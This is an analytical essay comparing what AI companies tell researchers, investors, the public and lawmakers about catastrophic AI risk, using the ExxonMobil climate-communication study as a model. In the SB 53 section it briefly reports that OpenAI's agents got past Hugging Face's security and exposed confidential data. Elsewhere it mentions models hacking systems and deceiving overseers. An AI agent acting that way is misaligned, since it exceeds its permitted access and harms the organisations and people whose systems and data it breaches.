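The accord mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. Such hacking is a mild form of loss of control, a risk that Alphabet and Meta had said little about to investors before their heads signed the accord. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

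No company agreed to slow down, however, and the accord has no penalties. It also does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump described it as "morally binding". A chief executive who wanted to appear responsible without accepting legal limits could easily sign it, so a signature is weak evidence of concern. Amodei's request for a law is stronger evidence, because such a law could be used against his own company.

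### Lobbying on state and federal laws

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of the companies' positions. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported it personally, although it would have covered xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

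SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, divided the companies less sharply. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final vote. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom and asked him to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed similar federal or European ones. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as having opposed SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates OpenAI's opposition to 2024, before SB 53 existed, so it probably refers to SB 1047. On SB 53, OpenAI is more accurately described as looking for a way around the state's rules than as fighting the bill outright.

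In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential data. OpenAI's own agents had done much the same to Hugging Face a month earlier. The request was a real change of position, but by then OpenAI would have had to improve its monitoring anyway.

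OpenAI gave up even less in its next announcement, on 9 September, when it backed four more Californian bills and described them as awaiting the governor's decision. Diario TI reports that, according to official records, two of them became law that same day. One of those two, SB 813, sets up a way to approve independent evaluators of AI risk but doesn't oblige any developer to hire one.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and might punish small companies for technical violations. After the governor signed a revised version that December, both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it and asked Congress for a national law.

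The fight in Washington has been about pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. That June, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing for the ban. Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that without a federal plan, the ban would leave the country with neither state rules nor national ones (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

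A company can support both pre-emption and safety rules, because a strong national law could be better than a patchwork of weak state ones. The effect on safety depends on what replaces the state laws. OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework in June 2026, which Mowshowitz reviews in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The company wanted the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to evaluate the most capable models, and it wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks. But CAISI could only recommend safeguards, so the plan would have ended states' power to regulate frontier safety without giving the federal government the power to block the release of a dangerous model.

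OpenAI's position had hardened by September, when it asked Congress for mandatory rules, including evaluation "gates" before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It still named no particular bill. One candidate was the bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced in July, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

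Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a strong law still faces Trump's veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

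### Money for elections

Companies and rich individuals have also spent money to influence who writes the laws, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The table separates money that companies gave from money that came from one executive's family. The amounts come from campaign finance filings, company announcements and reporting by the *New York Times*. They cover spending only up to February 2026, nine months before the elections.

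| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | What the recipient wants | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The company's | Its own super PACs for state elections | State politicians who favour the AI industry | About $65 million |
| Anthropic | The company's | Public First Action | Safety and transparency rules for AI | $20 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Personal | Leading the Future | One national framework in place of state laws | $25 million in 2025 |

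Leading the Future raised about $125 million in 2025. Its other main backer was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta and Leading the Future together had about $190 million by these early figures, more than nine times Anthropic's gift, although Public First Action was also seeking money from other donors.

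The Brockmans made the gift themselves, not through OpenAI, and readers of the company's policy papers could easily miss it. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, compares the gift with those papers. OpenAI's chief strategist, Chris Lehane, described the company's work with individual states as "reverse federalism", while its president was helping to pay for a campaign to override those states' laws. Brockman also signed the White House accord and co-wrote the post that said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. These positions are not strictly contradictory, since he could want firm federal rules and none from New York. But Leading the Future spent its money against a supporter of rules that already existed, before Congress had passed any of its own.

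Investors also fund the other side. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) claims that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy. The column is unreliable on these finances, since it credits Moskovitz with leading Anthropic's first major funding round, which another investor, Jaan Tallinn, led. The total presumably also includes research grants, because Moskovitz's foundation funds a lot of technical work, so it isn't directly comparable to election spending.

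OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta reported more than $26 million. These totals cover lobbying on all subjects, and Meta lobbies on many besides AI, including privacy and children's safety on its social networks.

### Two letters from employees

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, according to the New York Post (2024), and six signed anonymously. They named human extinction among the risks. They wanted companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and not to retaliate against people who spoke out. According to The Hill, they argued that without effective government oversight, employees were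 among the few people who could hold the companies to account. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

Over 100 current and former employees of the leading companies signed another letter that September, urging Newsom to approve SB 1047. The current employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta who signed were publicly disagreeing with their employers.

The July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was much less rebellious. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

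The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time Willison described it a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. By signing, Zhao went further in public than Zuckerberg had. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence also signed, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

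Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter isn't independent evidence of what OpenAI's staff think. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a supportive statement from the company, which said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". An employee who signed in 2024 risked a quarrel with management, but by 2026 an ambitious employee at OpenAI or Anthropic might have thought it wise to sign.

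If the laboratories employ 15,000 to 20,000 people, which is a rough guess, the 1,324 signatories are between 7% and 9% of their staff. The signatories are less than half a percent of the companies' combined workforce, which included about 190,000 people at Alphabet and about 79,000 at Meta at the end of 2025. This second comparison is unfair because most of those employees do not work on advanced AI.

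Neither percentage measures how many employees are worried, because employees chose whether to sign. Some who didn't sign must disagree with the letter, but others may never have seen it, may avoid petitions, or may consider this one too weak. The workforce is also self-selected. People who think building AGI is indefensible rarely apply to companies building it, and some employees who come to that view leave.

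### Resignations

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI could kill everyone within a decade. The post drew 165 million views, and Amodei published his first essay four days later.

Townhall's column points out that Coxon had been at Anthropic for at most four months, that he once held a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation, and that the first accounts to spread his post belonged to groups with money from a fund linked to Tallinn. His short stay is a fair reason to doubt how well he knew the company. The links to donors suggest that he was worried about AI before he arrived, but they don't show that he was wrong. The column also reports that 76% of a sample of accounts that shared the post were foreign, but most users of X live outside the United States.

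Some earlier resignations are stronger evidence, because the people involved knew more or gave up more. Jan Leike led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence until he resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI that spring after losing confidence that it would handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped such terms and let former staff keep their shares. Kokotajlo then helped organise the "right to warn" letter.

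Other departures are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning that the world was "in peril". He was referring to a series of connected crises, including AI, and said he might study poetry. Leike went straight from OpenAI to Anthropic, so he evidently objected to how OpenAI was building powerful AI rather than to anyone building it.

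Employees who stay also have doubts. According to VandeHei and Allen, their colleague Madison Mills reported in late November 2026 that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this, saying that Anthropic had delayed its release schedule and its next training run, but nobody has said how many employees held these views.

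### What surveys can add

A survey of randomly chosen employees could answer that question if most of them replied. No one seems to have published such a survey on catastrophic risk.

The closest thing to a survey of laboratory staff dates from 2021, when Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, including staff at OpenAI and DeepMind. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer among the 44 who replied was 30%. Almost everyone he asked had chosen to work on AI risk, so the result can't represent the views of the engineers who make up most of a laboratory's staff.

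In 2023, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed 51 experts from AGI laboratories, universities and civil society about safety practices. Nearly all agreed that laboratories should assess a model's risks before releasing it, and respondents from the laboratories tended to agree with the proposed practices more strongly than the others. The researchers chose people already prominent in the field and asked them what companies should do, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

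Larger surveys cover AI researchers in general. In one from 2023, which Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many respondents worked at universities or on problems unrelated to artificial general intelligence. The companies could easily show what their own employees think by asking the same question in an anonymous staff survey and publishing the answers and the response rate.

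## Comparing the project with the firm that owns it

The researchers, executives and lobbyists of an AI company often describe the danger differently, sometimes because they disagree. But a company could also benefit from the difference if its scientists satisfied experts by speaking candidly while its lobbyists persuaded lawmakers that there was nothing to regulate. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Baum (2018) considered whether AI companies might do something like this on purpose.

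### Baum's argument

Baum calls scepticism "politicised" when someone expresses it publicly for a purpose other than understanding the subject better. A company politicises scepticism if it voices doubt that superintelligence is possible in order to delay a law, but a scientist who has the same doubt and wants to find out doesn't. The two may use identical words, and one person can have both motives.

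His argument about companies has four steps:

1. Only two of the 45 projects in his 2017 survey dismissed concerns about AGI, so the projects themselves showed little sign of organised denial.
2. Very large companies owned several of the projects, and a parent company can take a different public line from its own researchers.
3. Companies have usually spread doubt about a risk when regulation threatened their profits. AGI could become very profitable, and governments could restrict it.
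4. ExxonMobil provides a precedent. Its scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicity questioned it.

Baum offered this as a possibility and found only hints of it among AI companies at the time. The motive is stronger now because the companies are worth far more and several governments have begun to regulate them.

He also thought the tactic could work unusually well, for three reasons. The people who know most about AI also build it, as if the agronomists who grew tobacco had been in charge of studying cancer. Experiments can't settle what a machine that doesn't yet exist would do. And companies such as Google and Facebook run the services where people get much of their information.

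Baum also foresaw that a company might profess concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for nature. Self-interest could therefore lead a company to deny the risk or to raise alarm about it, so a single statement is poor evidence of motive. When a company tells different audiences different things, that is harder to explain away.

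### How researchers measured the gap at ExxonMobil

ExxonMobil published some of its internal documents and a list of its scientists' papers to show that it had hidden nothing. "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind," it told its critics. Supran and Oreskes (2017) did so in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*. They compared this material with the company's "advertorials", paid advertisements in the *New York Times* written like opinion pieces.

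They read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each of the 187 documents, and as much of the rest as they needed. They marked passages that acknowledged or doubted that global warming was real and caused by humans, then coded each document as a whole as acknowledging this, doubting it, doing both or taking no position.

Doubt about warming was reasonable in 1980, so it would have been unfair to count all of it against the company. Supran and Oreskes excused doubt in documents up to 1990 about whether warming was happening, and in documents up to 1995 about whether humans were causing it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate change, first reached those two conclusions in those years. One of the two researchers coded all the documents, and the other also coded a random 36. They agreed on the overall code for 89% of those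 36.

The table's percentages are shares of the documents that took a position. Documents counted in neither of the last two columns either did what both columns describe or expressed only excusable doubt.

| Type of document | Documents | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming | Doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 72 | 47 | 83% | 2% |
| Other publications, such as reports and speeches | 47 | 35 | 66% | 17% |
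| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% | 5% at most |
| Advertisements | 36 | 26 | 12% | 81% |

In 1997, Mobil told readers of the *New York Times* that "the science of climate change is too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". Two years earlier, Mobil had helped write an industry primer that rejected the arguments of climate contrarians, and Exxon's main climate scientist had contributed to an IPCC chapter that found a "discernible human influence" on the climate.

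The figure for internal documents is the least reliable. All but two of the documents date from before the IPCC's 1990 report, so the coders excused nearly every doubt in them. Without that allowance, only 17% acknowledged human-caused warming outright, 22% doubted it and 61% did both. Supran and Oreskes conclude that the company's internal discussion was mixed and that its advertisements presented only the doubts. The contrast between the research and the advertisements is much more reliable because it hardly depends on the allowance.

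ExxonMobil has said that its researchers' work reflected what scientists knew at the time. Supran and Oreskes agree that this describes the company's research and internal documents, but their charge is about its advertising, so the statement doesn't answer it. Similarly, if someone accused Alphabet of playing down AI risk to lawmakers, the company could not rebut the accusation by listing Google DeepMind's safety papers.

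### ExxonMobil's reply

In 2020, an ExxonMobil vice president, Vijay Swarup, published a response in the same journal. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he argued that the study had confused two companies by contrasting Exxon's research with advertisements Mobil placed before the two merged in 1999. He added that Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" the advertisements, and that they were a tiny share of those Mobil ran. He also cited a review that criticised the study's method.

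Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that at most 4% of the companies' advertisements took any position on climate change, so the relevant sample was bound to be small. They also pointed out that ExxonMobil had paid for the critical review. Swarup had said only that the company requested it.

Supran and Oreskes (2020) then widened their search, examining 1,448 advertisements in *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on whether humans were warming the planet, 72% expressed doubt, compared with the 81% they first reported.

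Swarup's best point was about the merger, because a contrast between one company's scientists and another's advertisements would prove very little. But an internal report from 1983 shows that Mobil also knew about the danger. The report mentioned that "restrictions on fossil fuel" use might follow if the public became concerned. After the merger, ExxonMobil paid for doubtful advertisements in its own name. There is less evidence of what Mobil knew than of what Exxon knew, so the conclusion is strongest for the merged company.

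### A procedure for AI companies

A similar test for AI would hold the firm, the period and the claim constant, and vary the audience:

1. Choose one claim, such as "AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe". Statements about deepfakes or lost jobs don't count for or against it.
2. Choose one firm and a period of about a year, and check who owned the project at the time. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so xAI's framework of August 2025 isn't evidence of what SpaceX thought then.
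3. Collect what the firm told researchers, investors, the public and lawmakers, plus any internal documents that a leak or lawsuit has revealed.
4. Code each document as acknowledging the claim, doubting it, doing both or taking no position. Have a second person recode a sample.
5. Compare the audiences, and count silence separately from doubt.

The ExxonMobil percentages leave out documents that took no position. The same method would leave out an annual report that never mentions loss of control, so it matters to count such reports separately. The study also excluded shareholder reports, so it provides no benchmark for what a company in this position tells investors.

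Coders would also have to be careful with the word "risk". Supran and Oreskes found 15 advertisements from 2005 onwards that at least implicitly accepted human-caused warming. Thirteen used the word "risk", but none stated plainly that climate change was real and human-caused. In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021), they argue that the company used talk of climate "risk" and consumer "demand" to cast fossil fuels as a saviour. Similarly, an AI company that promises to manage "the risks of AI" without naming any implicitly accepts that risks exist but doesn't say what they are.

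### Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

The table gives the nearest thing each firm has said to each audience about AI escaping control.

| Audience | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and safety specialists | Google DeepMind's framework has thresholds for stealth and automated research (April 2026) | Its framework has a category for loss of control (April 2026) | It published a safety framework (February 2025) and promised a superintelligence that stays within limits (November 2025) |
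| Investors | Nothing on dangerous AI capabilities (annual report for 2024) | Nothing on dangerous AI capabilities (2024); stolen model weights as lost property (2025) | Nothing on dangerous AI capabilities (2024) |
| The public, from the chief executive | The risk of catastrophe is "actually pretty high" (June 2025) | "Novel safety concerns" (July 2025) | Legal liability will hold companies back (February 2025) |
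| Lawmakers | Opposed SB 1047 (2024); lobbied for a ban on state AI laws (2025); signed the White House accord (September 2026) | The same, plus about $65 million for state elections (by February 2026) | Lobbied for a ban on state AI laws (2025) |

These statements differ mostly in whether they acknowledge the danger or leave it out. None of them denies it, so on this evidence the three firms aren't now doing what ExxonMobil did.

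Alphabet's case is the best documented, since Google DeepMind already had a framework in 2024, the year the annual report covers. But Alphabet was not hiding the danger, since its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, discussed it publicly a few months later.

Meta is a weaker example because it added loss of control to its framework in April 2026, after the period its latest annual report covers. The difference between the two documents may only show that the company changed its mind. Its report for 2026 will allow a fairer comparison.

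At Microsoft, the clearest difference is between executives. In May 2023, chief technology officer Kevin Scott signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The next month, Satya Nadella told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". The two claims don't quite address the same question, since Nadella was talking about AGI's arrival and Scott about its danger.

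Older evidence is closer to what Baum feared. DeepMind was already doing safety research when Eric Schmidt dismissed the dangers in 2018, though he had just stepped down as Alphabet's executive chairman. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* that Mark Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

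That is almost exactly the motive in Baum's argument. But in 2016 Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and if he believes that, he has an honest reason to want lawmakers to ignore the fear.

When companies argue with lawmakers now, they mostly criticize the rules and don't dispute the risk. In a study of how AI companies capture regulation, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that the most common justifications were that rules stifle innovation, create red tape or harm the national interest. ExxonMobil argued this way too. Of its advertisements that took a position on climate change, 58% cast doubt on whether anyone could solve the problem at an acceptable cost, compared with 4% of the research papers. A coder who looked only for denial of the risk would miss this kind of opposition.

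### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are AGI projects themselves, so the useful comparison is between their safety staff, their leaders and their lobbyists.

The gap at OpenAI was widest in 2024. Jan Leike resigned over safety, and other current and former employees asked for a right to warn the public, while the company opposed SB 1047. That September, Sam Altman published an essay on the coming age of AI in which the only drawback he specified was disruption to the job market.

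In 2024, OpenAI's staff and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the public very different impressions of how much catastrophic risk mattered, though the company never denied the risk and had a safety framework that covered it. The difference was much smaller by late 2026, when Altman was calling for limits on superintelligence and the company was asking Congress for mandatory rules.

Anthropic has acknowledged the danger publicly, including to investors. In September 2026, one of its safety researchers, Evan Hubinger, put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned in its prospectus that its technology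 could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Even so, the warning is weaker in the prospectus. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages, but much of it covers ordinary matters such as keeping staff. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a passage about models that develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. The passage ends by noting that this "could adversely affect our business".

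Anthropic's staff and leaders disagree more about what to do about the danger than about whether it exists. Jacob Coxon resigned over the danger, whereas Amodei wants to keep building at a slower pace.

### Explaining the differences

A company deliberately spreading doubt would tend to do so most when a law was close. ExxonMobil's record fits this pattern. Supran and Oreskes found nine advertisements from 1997 alone, the year governments negotiated the Kyoto climate treaty, that cast doubt on climate change. By contrast, most heads of the AI companies now sound more alarmed than they did before lawmakers took an interest.

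The companies are willing to use this tactic. Kayser-Bril (2026) notes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that when Meta and YouTube were recently accused of designing addictive products, their experts argued that the evidence was too weak. If Alphabet and Meta were sued over AI that escaped control, they might well make the same argument.

Honest disagreement explains much of the difference. People who fear AI apply for safety jobs, while Microsoft's board chooses a chief executive for other reasons. Some people even accept that AI might replace humanity and don't mind. Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent human extinction by AI as "speciesist". One test of honesty is whether a person's view stays the same when they change employers. Yann LeCun dismissed fears of AI takeover when he was Meta's chief AI scientist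 and has kept criticising the alarm since leaving, though he now runs his own AI company.

Legal drafting explains the wording of investor documents better than it explains what they leave out. Lawyers have to connect each risk to the share price, which is why Anthropic's passage about runaway progress ends with harm to the business. But the law didn't stop Anthropic from mentioning existential risk, and SpaceX, which went public under the same rules, was much vaguer. Alphabet has a better excuse than SpaceX because AI is a smaller part of its business, but it also owns one of the projects most likely to build AGI.

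The lack of a scientific consensus is the biggest obstacle to copying the ExxonMobil study. The IPCC's reports gave the coders dates after which they could call doubt unreasonable, and nothing similar exists for AI. Most of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction below 10%, but a large minority did not. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Many of them may have changed their minds since, given how fast AI has improved.

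Without a consensus, coders could use a firm's own AGI project as the standard. Google DeepMind considers the possibility of a model deceiving its overseers plausible enough to test for. If Alphabet's lobbyists called the idea science fiction, the company would owe lawmakers an explanation, whatever the rest of the field believed.

### Is the alarm itself a strategy?

Many critics worry more that AI companies exaggerate the danger than that they will deny it. In The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus says the companies' talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to sell shares that month. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who calls the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

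The critics' case is strongest when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. A warning that a product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which is what investors want to hear. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that such a warning also presents the companies as humanity's indispensable guardians, who need enormous sums and the freedom to act as they see fit. Sincere founders would benefit from these warnings as much as cynical ones. Investors might even prefer sincere founders, because they are more convincing.

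Kayser-Bril adds that the warnings divert attention from harm that is happening now. Tobacco companies asked for more research into the harm they were causing, while AI executives point to a harm that hasn't happened. In March 2023, when European politicians were negotiating rules on matters such as discrimination and deepfakes, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on powerful new models, but none of them observed it.

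Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that a company has nothing to lose in the near term by talking about extinction. They reason that if superintelligence turns out to be controllable, the companies keep their profits, and if it doesn't, everyone may be dead and profits won't matter.

The timing and sources of the warnings are a problem for the claim that they are marketing. Altman wrote about extinction in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google in 2023, puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and he runs no AI company. Altman sounded less worried as OpenAI became more valuable. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." If warning of extinction were good marketing, he would have had little reason to soften his warnings just as large investments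 arrived.

The largest technology companies didn't use catastrophic risk as marketing either. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has probably profited more from AI than anyone, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. A critic could fairly answer that these companies already had customers and cash, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic needed an extraordinary story to raise billions in their early years. But the marketing theory would then apply only to start-ups, rather than to the whole industry.

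In their corporate documents, the large developers that Saeri and colleagues studied acknowledged discrimination far more often than misalignment. These documents also give little support to the idea that companies discuss future harms at the expense of present ones.

Loi and colleagues leave out the outcomes between full control and extinction. A company could survive a smaller disaster and then face lawsuits and strict new laws. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could harm its business. The claim that companies risk nothing by talking about catastrophe is also less true than it was in 2025, because Amodei has since backed a law that would let the government block the training of his own company's models.

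The charge that AI companies want favourable rules is stronger than the charge that they want publicity. Companies that helped write their own rules would probably benefit, as David Sacks suspects. This matters for how the rules are written, but it has no bearing on whether AI could escape control, because a warning made for entirely cynical reasons might still be true.

### Evidence that would settle it

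The most informative evidence is a sacrifice that a company makes alone. Most proposals to slow down depend on other companies doing the same, and a company that expects everyone else to refuse can safely offer to stop. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a worldwide pause on the condition that no competitor used it to get ahead, a condition that was unlikely to be met.

OpenAI may have given up more. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported in late September that OpenAI was holding back a new model after it did poorly in safety tests, and that Altman had signalled that OpenAI wouldn't go ahead with its share sale amid growing safety risks. Giving up a sale that might raise tens of billions of dollars would be strong evidence of concern, but OpenAI had also been losing ground to Anthropic and might have preferred to wait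 anyway.

A company's spending is harder to fake than its public statements. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It gave investors no figure for its spending on safety. The 6% share seems low for a company whose chief executive has put the chance of disaster at 25%, but some safety work needs little computing power, so the share of researchers' time would also be useful. If Anthropic published both shares every quarter, outsiders could see whether they rose along with its warnings.

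Anthropic continued to warn about risk after it went public in November 2026. Amodei published his proposal for a law at the end of that month, and the company delayed its next training run. This counts against the simplest version of the marketing theory, in which the warnings were a way to sell shares and should have faded after the listing. The evidence is not decisive, because the company still cares about its share price and only a few weeks had passed. Warnings that continued through a year of falling revenue would be stronger evidence.

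A company's lobbying is informative when supporting a real bill would inconvenience the company. Common Dreams quotes a critic who argues that if the threat is serious enough to demand urgent government action, it is serious enough for binding rules and independent oversight. A sincere company would support a specific bill that restricted its own models, and would keep supporting it after amendments removed the parts that hurt its rivals more than itself. OpenAI's request for mandatory rules would be more convincing if OpenAI named the bill it wanted Congress to pass.

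Internal documents would be the best evidence. Much of what the public knows about ExxonMobil comes from memos that journalists obtained decades after employees wrote them. A memo showing an AI company's staff discussing which danger would most impress investors would be damning, while a private argument for delaying a profitable model, written before outsiders knew of the problem, would be good evidence of sincerity. Companies could make such evidence available sooner by giving outside auditors their internal risk estimates and the minutes of their release decisions, and letting the auditors publish any that contradict what the companies have told investors or lawmakers.
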